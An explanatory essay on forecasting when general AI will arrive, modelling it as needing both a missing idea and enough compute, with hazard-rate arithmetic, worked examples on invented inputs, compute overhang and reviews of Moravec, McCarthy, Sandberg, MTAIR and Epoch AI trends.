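# Forecasting general AI when it needs both a missing idea and enough computing power

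## The two requirements: a missing idea and enough computing power

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has published long studies of the question, uses nearly the same definition. Forecasters disagree widely about when general AI will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about what is still lacking. The insight-centred view is that general AI mainly requires one or more ideas that nobody has had yet. A compute-anchored forecast combines an estimate of how much calculation general AI takes with a date by which that much will be available. This amount of calculation is usually called compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and they call a factor of ten an order of magnitude.

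Both views could be true at once. An enormous computer won't produce general AI if nobody knows what program to run on it, and having the right program isn't enough if the computer is a million times too slow.

### McCarthy and Moravec

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, held an unusually strong form of the view that AI needs new ideas more than faster computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, written for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers believe "new fundamental ideas are required", and concluded that nobody can predict when human-level intelligence will come. He himself thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In an earlier set of slides, McCarthy (2004) put the wait at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and answered "No" to the question of whether another factor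 of 1,000 in computer speed, or bigger neural nets, would be enough.

McCarthy thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. If a program needed a great deal of computation to match a person, he took that as a sign that its designers did not understand the mechanisms involved. For example, chess programs played at grandmaster level by examining huge numbers of positions, but he expected programs of human strength to need far less computation once people understood how humans play.

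Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had argued nearly the opposite three decades earlier, as a graduate student at the Stanford laboratory that McCarthy directed. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. He supposed that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-pixel image ten times a second, or 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for each operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this factor to about 100,000 because not every operation has to cover the whole image. He separately estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second.

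The cost of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors went into cars and washing machines, and tenfold over the five after that. A million dollars bought roughly a thousand PDP-10 equivalents in 1976, so by about 1986 it should buy a million. This is already a complete compute-anchored forecast, because it combines a compute requirement with a price trend to get a date.

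Moravec argued that intelligence would follow from enough computing power, as flight had followed from enough engine power. Designers with weak engines struggled, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and the first clumsy aeroplanes could be refined later. He also argued that more processing power would let researchers compare, by experiment, rival schemes that they could not yet run, and that the results would suggest better ones. He was impatient with colleagues who hoped to find the laws of intelligence first, and wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction.

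McCarthy replied within about two weeks with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the day would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, which McCarthy called "simply false." McCarthy argued that existing computers could test the claim, because a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer, only later. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. So if a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody should be able to demonstrate it.

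That is a good objection to the claim that the programs were ready and only the speed was lacking. It is a much weaker objection to the point about experiments, since a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't test many designs. McCarthy partly conceded this, writing that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase". Moravec later came to see the disagreement as depending on the task. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that the view that existing hardware was sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning", but found it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

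Moravec's predicted dates moved later over time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, some four decades later than in the 1976 forecast, though at a lower price than that forecast's million dollars. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) records further revisions, from a 1988 prediction of general AI in 2010 to a 1999 prediction of 2040. It still calls the record of brain-based forecasts "surprisingly good" compared with what contemporaries would probably have said. McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years is a weak forecast because it is so wide that it could hardly be wrong.

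### Forecasting from one requirement alone

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model that forecasts when general AI will arrive based on the rate of new insights, without considering compute. Its members listed past discoveries in AI that they judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s design for neural networks that handle sequences. They fitted a straight line to the count of these discoveries since 1945, which assumes that insights arrive at a steady rate. The user supplies a probability distribution over the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found, and the model uses the line to convert each possible share into a date.

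The model's forecast depends almost entirely on the share of the necessary research that has already been done. Suppose eighty years of research have produced 80% of what is necessary. At a steady rate, the rest takes another 20 years. If the true share is 50%, the wait is 80 years, and at 10% it is 720. Since nobody knows the share, the forecast has a very long tail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported it in a review of forecasts as a 4% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. (The review pools forecasts of general AI with forecasts of "transformative" AI, a term for AI with an economic impact like that of the industrial revolution.) Epoch's staff gave the model only 3% of the weight in their average of model-based forecasts. The assumption of a steady rate could be wrong in either direction, since discoveries may slow down if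 the easy ones are gone or speed up if the field is larger.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated the computing power requirement by asking how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform. The main calculation starts with the number of signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons, each second. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on Carlsmith's preferred figures a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

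In 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip could reach about 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten of them, for $100,000, would have matched the central estimate, but general AI did not appear. Carlsmith had warned against inferring that enough computing power would be sufficient, because the estimate depends on having "the right software, which may be very hard to create", and covers only running a system, not creating one.

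### Experiments, final training and running

Running a system means using it once it exists, and the computing power this takes is naturally measured in FLOP per second. Both McCarthy and Moravec in 1976 had mainly this in mind, because they expected people to write most of the program. Modern systems learn their programs through training, which means running a network repeatedly on examples while adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. The computation used in training is measured as a total in FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Compute therefore provides part of what McCarthy expected to come from ideas, which is one reason the old disagreement is hard to restate cleanly today.

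Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to try out ideas before they commit to a final training run. It can be scarce even when labour is plentiful. In the AI Futures Project's model, further automation of programming matters less and less because compute for experiments runs short.

Suppose a system runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and learns at a human pace from thirty years of experience, or about 10^9 seconds. Its final training then takes 10^24 FLOP. If the laboratory first tests 200 designs, each using a hundredth of that compute, the experiments take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the final training. Running the finished system for an hour takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/280,000 of the training compute. A computer large enough to finish the training in a year could afterwards run about 32 copies of the system at once.

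The statement "there is enough compute" is therefore incomplete unless we know what the compute is for. The compute threshold is the amount needed to build general AI once the idea is known, which in practice is mostly the compute for the final training run. Compute for experiments affects how soon someone finds the idea.

### What counts as a missing idea

For a forecast, an idea counts as missing if no feasible amount of compute would produce general AI without it, but some feasible amount would with it. An improvement that only makes training cheaper doesn't count, because general AI would still arrive without it, but later or at greater expense. If several ideas are missing, the idea date is the day someone finds the last one.

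"Feasible" here means feasible with the compute people can get within the period of the forecast. Evolution produced human intelligence without any ideas, so a large enough blind search might do so again. One of the biological anchors, a family of estimates that tie the compute requirement to facts about nature, estimates that such a search would take up to 10^52 FLOP. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second and would need around 8 × 10^26 years to do that much. So an idea that blind search could replace in principle can still be necessary in practice.

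Backpropagation is formally just a way to save computing, but it saves so much that for large networks it belongs with the missing ideas, at least until someone shows that a substitute works at scale. To train a network, one has to know how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The naive method is to nudge the weights one at a time and rerun the network after each nudge, which for a billion weights means a billion runs for a single step of learning. Backpropagation gets all the answers from one backward pass, and the whole step takes roughly as much computing as three ordinary runs. For a network of that size, this reduces the computing needed by a factor of more than 100 million, and the factor grows with the network. Some substitutes are better than the naive method, such as nudging many weights at random together, but they give noisier answers. In a forum thread, *What were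 the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, one contributor named just two advances as the backbone of the current boom, the general technique behind backpropagation, which is an idea, and the use of graphics chips for computing, which supplies computing power.

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, looks more like an efficiency improvement than an indispensable idea. Earlier designs such as the LSTM read a text one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words of a training passage in parallel, which suits graphics chips, and it connects distant words directly. Yet LSTMs could already learn to predict text, and they improved with size. Without the transformer, language models would most likely have reached similar abilities using more computing power, although that conclusion would change if the older designs stop improving at some scale.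 The Median Group's list ranks discoveries by significance, so it counts both kinds of advance alike, and a forecaster cannot use it to count only the indispensable ones.

The hardest case is a learning rule that the brain uses and nobody has identified. People learn from far less data than neural networks do, and they go on learning as they work. In the AI Futures Project's post, Daniel Kokotajlo dismisses most talk about the limits of current methods, arguing that the past decade overcame one supposed limitation after another, but he makes a partial exception for these two abilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of a return to an "age of research". If existing methods can make up the difference with a thousand times more data and compute, the brain's rule would only reduce the amount needed. It is a missing idea if existing methods can't make up the difference at any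 scale people can afford. Because the rule is unknown, nobody can yet tell which is true, so a forecaster has to put a probability on each possibility.

### Putting a probability on discovery

A cumulative probability is the chance that something has happened by a given date, such as the insights model's 8% by 2050. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. A forecaster who gives 30% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 70% by 2080 has a median of 2045, and would have the same median if the probability didn't reach 70% until 2300.

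The discovery hazard is the chance per unit of time that someone finds the idea, given that nobody has found it yet. If the idea is still missing at the start of a year in 100 possible histories, and someone finds it during that year in seven of them, the hazard is about 7% a year. In the insights model, 96 of every 100 histories still lack the necessary insights in 2030 and 92 still lack them in 2050, which implies a hazard of about 0.2% a year. Between 2050 and 2100 the hazard falls to about 0.16% a year, because in that model a long wait is evidence that many insights were missing.

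When the hazard stays constant at a rate h, the waiting time follows what mathematicians call an exponential distribution. The chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−ht), so the cumulative probability of discovery is

P(found within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht).

Setting this to one half gives a median of ln 2 / h, or 0.693 / h. For example, a hazard of 7% a year gives a median of 9.9 years. The cumulative probability is then 30% after five years, 75% after twenty and 97% after fifty. (The 7% is a continuous rate. If it were instead the chance of success in each whole year, the median would be about 9.6 years.) The average wait is 1 / h, or 14.3 years, which is longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. With a constant hazard, the median remaining wait is still 9.9 years after ten years without success.

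This gives a way to read McCarthy's "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years". A constant hazard of 1% a year puts about 94% of the probability between 5 and 500 years, with a median of 69 years. Someone can therefore believe that the date is unpredictable and still have a definite, though wide, probability distribution for it. But nothing in McCarthy's words justifies a hazard of 1% rather than 0.5% or 3%, or one that stays the same while computers become a million times cheaper.

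A forecast can combine the two requirements in several ways. The simplest treats the idea date and the compute date as independent, with general AI arriving on the later of the two. Moravec's argument about experiments suggests that the dates are linked, because cheaper compute raises the chance of finding the idea in a given year. A stricter version counts only attempts made with some minimum amount of compute, so decades of failure on small machines are weak evidence that the idea is hard to find. A new idea can also lower the amount of compute needed. Finally, if people use compute to run AI systems that do the research, more hardware helps to find the missing idea too.

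## Arrival as the later of two dates

The simplest way to combine the two requirements is to give each its own date. The idea date, T_I, is the date on which someone finds the missing idea. The compute date, T_C, is the date on which the compute available to a leading project first reaches the threshold. General AI arrives on the later of the two:

T = max(T_I, T_C).

If the idea comes in 2035 and the compute in 2031, general AI arrives in 2035. It would still arrive in 2035 if the compute had come in 2028. (The model leaves out the time it takes to build and train the system once both requirements are in place.)

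Nobody knows either date, so each has a cumulative probability, F_I(t) for the idea and F_C(t) for the compute. General AI exists by time t only if both dates fall before t. If the dates are independent, so that learning one would tell a forecaster nothing about the other, the chance of both is the product:

F(t) = F_I(t) × F_C(t).

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same events tend to bring both dates forward, the product of the two probabilities is too low. Tom Davidson's conjunctive model, an Open Philanthropy forecast, also requires two conditions to hold at once.

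Multiplying two probabilities below 100% gives a number smaller than either, so the joint median is later than both separate medians. If both dates have a median of 2045, the chance that both requirements are in place by then is only 25%. The joint median comes when each probability reaches about 71%, and how long that takes depends on the later part of each forecast. The forecaster in the previous section gave 30% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 70% by 2080. If both dates had that distribution, the joint probability in 2080 would be 49%, so the joint median would fall just after 2080.

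The average of the later date is also usually later than either date's own average. Suppose a project consists of two tasks that run side by side, and each is equally likely to take 5 years or 15. Each takes 10 years on average, but the project finishes in 5 years only if both tasks do, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it takes 15, so its average duration is 12.5 years. PERT, a scheduling method from the 1950s, left out this effect and so gave completion dates that were too early. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, call the shortfall the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality. A forecaster who reports the later of the best guesses for the idea and the compute makes the same mistake.

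### A worked example

This example uses invented inputs. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

Suppose the discovery hazard is 7% a year, which puts the median idea date 9.9 years from now. Suppose also that the threshold is most likely about 100 times today's compute (two orders of magnitude), with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders. The threshold then has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 3 and 3,000 times today's compute. If available compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it covers two orders in four years, and the standard deviation of 1.5 orders becomes three years. So T_C follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of 3. About 9% of that distribution lies in the past, which represents the possibility that McCarthy was right and existing computers are already big enough.

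| Years from now | Idea found | Enough compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| 4 | 24% | 50% | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| 20 | 75% | almost 100% | 75% |

The joint median is about 10.2 years. A forecast based only on compute would be four years, but the joint probability of arrival by then is just 12%. A forecast based only on the idea would be 9.9 years, which is close to the joint median, but it would overstate the probability of arrival within two years, at 13% rather than the joint model's 3%. With these inputs, the compute requirement mostly rules out early arrivals and has almost no effect after ten years.

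General AI arrives when the later of the two requirements is met, and that requirement is the binding one. The chance that the idea binds is the chance that it is still missing on the date when there is enough computing power, averaged over the distribution of possible compute dates. If the compute date is exactly four years away, for example, the chance is e^(−0.07 × 4), or 76%. The average over the whole distribution is also about 76%.

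That figure covers all possible arrival dates together, and it would change a great deal if we knew the date. If general AI arrived four years from now, there would be about a 55% chance that compute was the last requirement to be met. If it arrived in ten years, the chance would be about 21%, and in fifteen years it would be below 1%, because computers would almost certainly have been powerful enough for some time.

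| Inputs | Median arrival (years) | Average arrival (years) | Chance that the idea binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.2 | 15.0 | 76% |
| Compute grows half as fast | 13.5 | 16.9 | 60% |
| Compute grows twice as fast | 9.9 | 14.5 | 87% |
| Discovery hazard doubled | 6.7 | 8.4 | 60% |

Halving the growth of compute delays the median arrival date by more than three years, but doubling it brings that date forward by only a few months, because general AI still can't arrive before someone has the idea. Doubling the hazard for the idea has a much larger effect, since the idea usually comes later than the compute.

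Slower compute growth and a doubled hazard each give a 60% chance that the idea arrives after the computing power. This chance depends only on how fast the two processes run relative to each other, which is the same in both cases. The cases differ only in overall speed.

### What is worth speeding up

The requirement most likely to bind isn't necessarily the best one to speed up. Project schedulers use a criticality index for each path, a chain of tasks that have to follow one another. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines the index as the probability that the path takes at least as long as every other. With only two requirements, the criticality index of each is the probability that it binds.

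If something brings one date forward a little, the expected arrival moves forward by that amount times the probability that this date is the later of the two. In the original example, finding the idea a year sooner brings the average arrival forward by about nine months, while getting the compute a year sooner brings it forward by about two and a half months. If bringing either date forward a year cost the same, the money would be better spent on the idea.

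But the costs may be very different. In the version where compute grows half as fast, the idea has a 60% chance of arriving last. A project could bring the compute date forward by three years by buying 5.6 times as much compute, which would bring the average arrival date forward by about a year. Bringing the idea date forward by one year would gain about seven months. If the project can afford the extra compute, and no known way of organising research would find the idea more than a year sooner, compute is the better purchase, even though the idea is more likely to arrive last.

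The rule for small changes fails for large ones, because speeding up a requirement makes it less likely to be the later of the two. *Functional estimation of activity criticality indices and sensitivity analysis of expected project completion time* (2017) describes a method that allows for this. It simulates a project with several expected durations for one task, records how often the task is critical at each duration, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve can be used to estimate how much sooner the whole project would finish if that task were shortened.

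In the two-date model, even if unlimited compute became available tomorrow, the average arrival in the original example would move only from 15.0 years to 14.3, which is the average wait for the idea alone. If someone found the idea tomorrow instead, the average would drop to 4.1 years. This contrast depends heavily on the assumption that more compute doesn't help people find the idea, which Moravec would have disputed.

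### Compute overhang

When the idea comes last, compute has already passed the threshold. Compute overhang is the amount by which compute exceeds the threshold when someone finds the idea. In orders of magnitude, it equals the yearly growth of compute multiplied by the delay, T_I − T_C. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes essentially the same situation, in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software arrives. If people can divert that hardware to AI, there will probably be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. If the software comes first, the first systems are very expensive and stay rare for a while.

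The invented system in the previous section needed 10^24 FLOP for its final training, and a computer that could do this in a year could then run about 32 copies. Suppose the idea arrives six years after the compute date, and compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The available computer is then 1,000 times bigger than necessary. If its processors could share the training perfectly, they would finish in under nine hours, and the computer could then run about 32,000 copies. Six years isn't an unusually long delay. If the idea is still missing on the compute date and the hazard is a constant 7% a year, the median further wait is 9.9 years, which would mean an overhang of about five orders of magnitude.

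Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, argued from this that a late idea would make the arrival more sudden. His *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk given with Carl Shulman. He reasoned that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI should use about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They would have little left over for extra copies, and the growth of hardware would limit what happened next. If software is the obstacle, hardware should already be well past what is necessary when the AI arrives, so its builders could immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change and pessimists a late and very sharp one, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a change that is "late but smooth".

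A sharp change would also come with less warning. Sandberg expected that if a last insight made everything work after decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared and developers would have strong incentives to compromise on safety. He thought building protective institutions in advance would be very hard, since few people will pay to maintain them against something that looks unlikely. He proposed, as one alternative, aiming for an earlier change, limited by hardware, through brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Researchers could speed that up by working harder on scanning and neuroscience, though he warned that the same overhang would build up if the neuroscience stalled.

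The argument is convincing about a late idea but less so about a late arrival, because general AI could also arrive late if the compute threshold is very high or compute grows slowly, and then there would be no overhang. In the worked example, general AI nearly always arrives late because the idea came late, but only because the inputs make it almost certain that there will be enough compute within about ten years.

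How suddenly general AI arrives also depends on how much the last idea adds. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats this separately from overhang. If many breakthroughs of similar size are still missing, each one adds a little, and the last turns a nearly general AI into a general one. A sudden jump is more likely if only a few are missing, or if the rest of the system hardly works without the last one. Arrival can also be sudden when compute is the limit, if a system with almost enough compute is much less capable than one with enough.

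### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Four years after the talk, Sandberg built a model in which the arrival date is also the latest of several dates. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when brain emulation might become possible. Emulation requires enough affordable computing power, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a program. The neuroscience corresponds to the missing idea.

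The model draws each date at random, takes the latest, and repeats this 100,000 times. For the computing date, it picks the level of detail the simulation needs, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future path for computing prices based on historical data. Sandberg assumes that serious research on scanning starts within the next 30 years and succeeds about a decade later. The neuroscience date has a much wider spread, because he saw no good way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem.

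Assuming brain emulation arrives at all, the median date was 2064. Computing power came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. An earlier version of the model used different historical data on computing. Its median was similar, at 2059, but neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios and computing power in only 32%. A forecaster can therefore have a fairly stable date and still have little idea which requirement will be met last. A third version, in which computing improves at a steady exponential rate, put the median at 2115, with computing power generally last. Sandberg called these shares "highly model-dependent" and advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

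The model also calculates how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the first becomes possible. That number is at most one, by definition, if computing power comes last, but it can be enormous if scanning or neuroscience does. Most scenarios fell below 1,000, but some reached billions or more when the brain turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came late. Sandberg wasn't sure how much weight such extreme cases deserve.

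These results fit the 2010 argument about overhang, but not the claim that a late arrival has to be sharp. Scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience tended to come earlier than those limited by computing power, partly because research had to start within 30 years, and partly because in some scenarios computing power levelled off and only just reached the requirement, very late. Scenarios of this last kind arrive late with no overhang, and they would come with plenty of warning because researchers could emulate smaller animals first.

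### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built the most detailed model of this type. David Manheim introduced it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) as an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and turn the map into software. The team was still asking experts to criticize this preliminary version and had not yet filled in most of the numbers. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022.

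The project forecasts "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or can quickly learn to. This is close to general AI, but leaves out tasks of no economic importance. The model includes six paths to it:

- simulated evolution
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements
- hybrids of deep learning and older symbolic methods
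- designs based on cognitive science
- brain emulation
- "neuromorphic" systems, which borrow the brain's low-level parts but not its overall plan

A seventh category covers methods that nobody has proposed yet. Each path generally succeeds on the later of its hardware date and its software date, and the earliest successful path gives the arrival date. With k standing for the path, this is

T = min over k of max(T_I,k, T_C,k).

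On the hardware side, the model divides a project's budget by the price of compute to get the amount available each year. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and grows, up to about 1% of the richest country's GDP if a government runs something like the Apollo programme. Compute prices fall until Moore's law ends, then keep falling at a new and uncertain rate. Estimates of how much compute general AI requires come mostly from the biological anchors, with a wide range around each.

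Software was harder to forecast. The project's members wrote that they weren't sure how to model success on the hybrid path, and asked for suggestions. They fell back on a rough rule that the software is probably easier to create if small improvements in intelligence are easy near the human level. They had the same difficulty with the cognitive-science path. For unknown methods they used the history of the field, in which six proposed methods in 65 years suggest about a 9% chance of a new one each year. That rate doesn't measure whether a new method would work, so they considered giving any new method the average chance of success of the others, perhaps after a delay of 20 years. The lack of a good software forecast is a serious gap, because people with an insight-centred view think the software date is the one that matters.

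The team also noticed two opposite biases in the structure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every true date is ten years away and each estimate is equally likely to be three years too early or three years too late. If a path requires both hardware and software (an AND gate), its forecast is the later of the two estimates. This is 13 years three times out of four, so the average is 11.5 years, which is too late. If either of two alternatives is enough (an OR gate), the forecast is the earlier estimate, which averages 8.5 years and is too early. The AND-gate bias comes from errors in the estimates, whereas the Jensen gap comes from ignoring real variation in the dates and makes forecasts too early.

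MTAIR's members didn't know which of their two biases was larger, and left both uncorrected. With the same invented numbers, the answer seems to depend on how much the paths have in common. If there are six paths, each an AND gate, and all the errors are independent, the average forecast is 8.1 years, so the OR gate's bias is larger. But the paths all use one estimate of future hardware. If they share the same hardware error and only the software errors are independent, the average is almost exactly ten years, so the biases cancel.

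Errors in the estimates won't cancel if they tend to go in the same direction, which is common in practice. Trietsch and Baker looked at nine projects by one organisation. If the manager had used PERT to set due dates with an estimated 90% chance of being met, eight of the nine projects would have been late, mainly because the task time estimates were too optimistic.

### How fast compute is growing

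According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The worked example assumes slower growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of training has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing by about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these would multiply compute by about 5.2 a year, which is close to the measured rate.

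Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier systems to reach that limit around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but only up to a point, because the leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the total supply of AI compute. Once they own a large share of that supply, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend more on how fast the world makes chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, and yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

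The next table puts these rates into the worked example, keeping the invented hazard and threshold. It is an illustration, like the earlier ones.

| Compute grows as fast as | Orders of magnitude a year | Median arrival (years) | Chance that the idea binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 0.70 | 9.9 | 82% |
| AI chip sales | 0.40 | 10.8 | 72% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.17 | 16.9 | 50% |

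If compute growth slowed to the rate at which chip sales are growing, the forecast would change little. If spending stopped growing and only better chips added compute, the median arrival date would be seven years later than at the current pace, and enough compute would be as likely as the missing idea to come last.

A much higher threshold would matter more than these figures suggest. At the current pace, compute would reach a million times today's level in about 8.6 years. But if training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year until then, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $46 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. So a forecaster can't use the current growth rate to date a threshold that high. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their present rate, reaching it would take about 35 years.

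## Cheaper experiments and the rate of discovery

In the two-date model, compute can grow a thousandfold without making the idea any easier to find. If cheaper experiments help people to find it, as Moravec thought, the discovery hazard should rise with experiment compute. Write E(t) for the experiment compute that researchers use per year at time t, and E₀ for what they use now. The simplest formula connecting the two is

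λ(t) = λ₀ × (E(t) / E₀)^β.

Here λ(t) is the hazard at time t, λ₀ is the hazard at today's level of compute, and β is the percentage by which the hazard rises, approximately, when experiment compute grows by 1%. If β is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the chance of success, as with lottery tickets, while if β is 0, compute makes no difference. In between, extra experiments help less and less, since researchers run the promising ones first and different teams often test the same thing. With β at 0.2, doubling the compute raises the hazard by only 15%, and it takes 32 times as much compute to double it.

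Two recent models of AI development, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), use a similar exponent of one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The exponent is an input to their scenarios, and it applies to the steady improvement of AI systems, which could easily respond more to compute than the search for a single missing idea does.

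### A worked example

The inputs are again invented, and the results are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the hazard is 3% a year today, β is 0.2, and experiment compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a continuous growth rate g of 1.151. Then E(t)/E₀ = e^(gt), and the hazard is λ₀e^(βgt). The hazard grows by 26% a year, reaching 9.5% after five years and 30% after ten.

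To get a probability from a changing hazard, we add up the hazard over time. The total up to time t is the cumulative hazard,

Λ(t) = (λ₀ / βg) × (e^(βgt) − 1),

and the chance that someone has found the idea by then is 1 − e^(−Λ(t)). A waiting time of this kind follows the Gompertz distribution, named after a nineteenth-century actuary who noticed that human death rates rise exponentially with age. Setting Λ(t) equal to ln 2 gives the median:

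median = ln(1 + βg ln 2 / λ₀) / βg.

With these inputs it is 8.0 years.

| Years from now | Compute grows by 0.5 orders a year | Growth halves | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 69% | 43% | 26% |
| 15 | 98% | 70% | 36% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 90% | 45% |
| Median | 8.0 years | 11.3 years | 23.1 years |

These dates depend only on the product of β and g, so halving β gives the same 11.3 years as halving the growth of compute. If β is 0.5, the median falls to 4.6 years.

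After ten years without a discovery, the median remaining wait in this model falls from 8.0 years to less than two, because researchers are by then running 100,000 times as many experiments. With a constant hazard, it would stay the same. The 98% chance of discovery within 15 years depends on treating λ₀ and β as known, but the values used here are invented and nobody knows the true ones.

### Adding the compute threshold

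If the compute date has a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of 3, as in the two-date example, the median time until both the idea and the compute are available is about 8.4 years, only slightly longer than the median for the idea alone.

If compute grows half as fast, the compute date moves to a mean of 8 years with a standard deviation of 6, and the idea also takes longer to find. The joint median becomes about 13.4 years, a delay of five years. The delay was a little over three years in the two-date model, where slower growth affected only the compute date. The two models differ more when the growth of compute doubles. The joint median then moves forward by three years, to 5.4, compared with only a few months in the two-date model.

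If compute stopped growing altogether, there would be no median. The chance of general AI could never exceed the 9% chance that existing computers are already big enough, however long people went on looking for the idea. (This ignores ideas that lower the threshold.)

The idea still comes last in about 78% of cases. But here, buying compute is also a way of finding the idea, so this is not a reason to spend money on the search for it rather than on compute. It would be in the two-date model, if both cost the same.

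Uncertainty about the growth of compute also makes the two dates depend on each other. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. The chance that both requirements are in place within ten years is 47%, but multiplying their overall probabilities gives 45%. Assuming independence is therefore wrong, but with these inputs the error is small. Misjudging how a slowdown affects the search for the idea causes a much larger error.

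### Innovation races

Since at least the 1970s, economists have modelled discovery using a hazard that rises with research effort. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled a race between identical firms for a prize. Each firm pays a sum at the start, which sets its hazard of making the discovery, and that hazard stays constant over time. More spending raises the hazard, with returns that may increase at first but eventually diminish. When more firms enter the race, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average. Loury also found that firms spend more than is best for society, since some of the spending duplicates rivals' work.

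The firms' attempts in this model are independent, so their hazards add up. If each laboratory's hazard depends on its own compute with β at 0.2, ten laboratories with a tenth of the compute each would have a combined hazard 6.3 times that of one laboratory with all of it. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their attempts are far from independent, and dividing the compute would raise the combined hazard by much less. It is safer to let E stand for the whole field's experiment compute and to choose a β low enough to allow for duplication between laboratories.

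Aghion and Howitt (1992), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, used the same kind of hazard to explain economic growth. Innovations arrive at random, at a rate that depends on the number of skilled workers doing research, and each one makes the economy more productive until the next replaces it. This is the formula above with researchers in place of compute. Their model has repeated innovations, whereas the missing idea has to be found only once.

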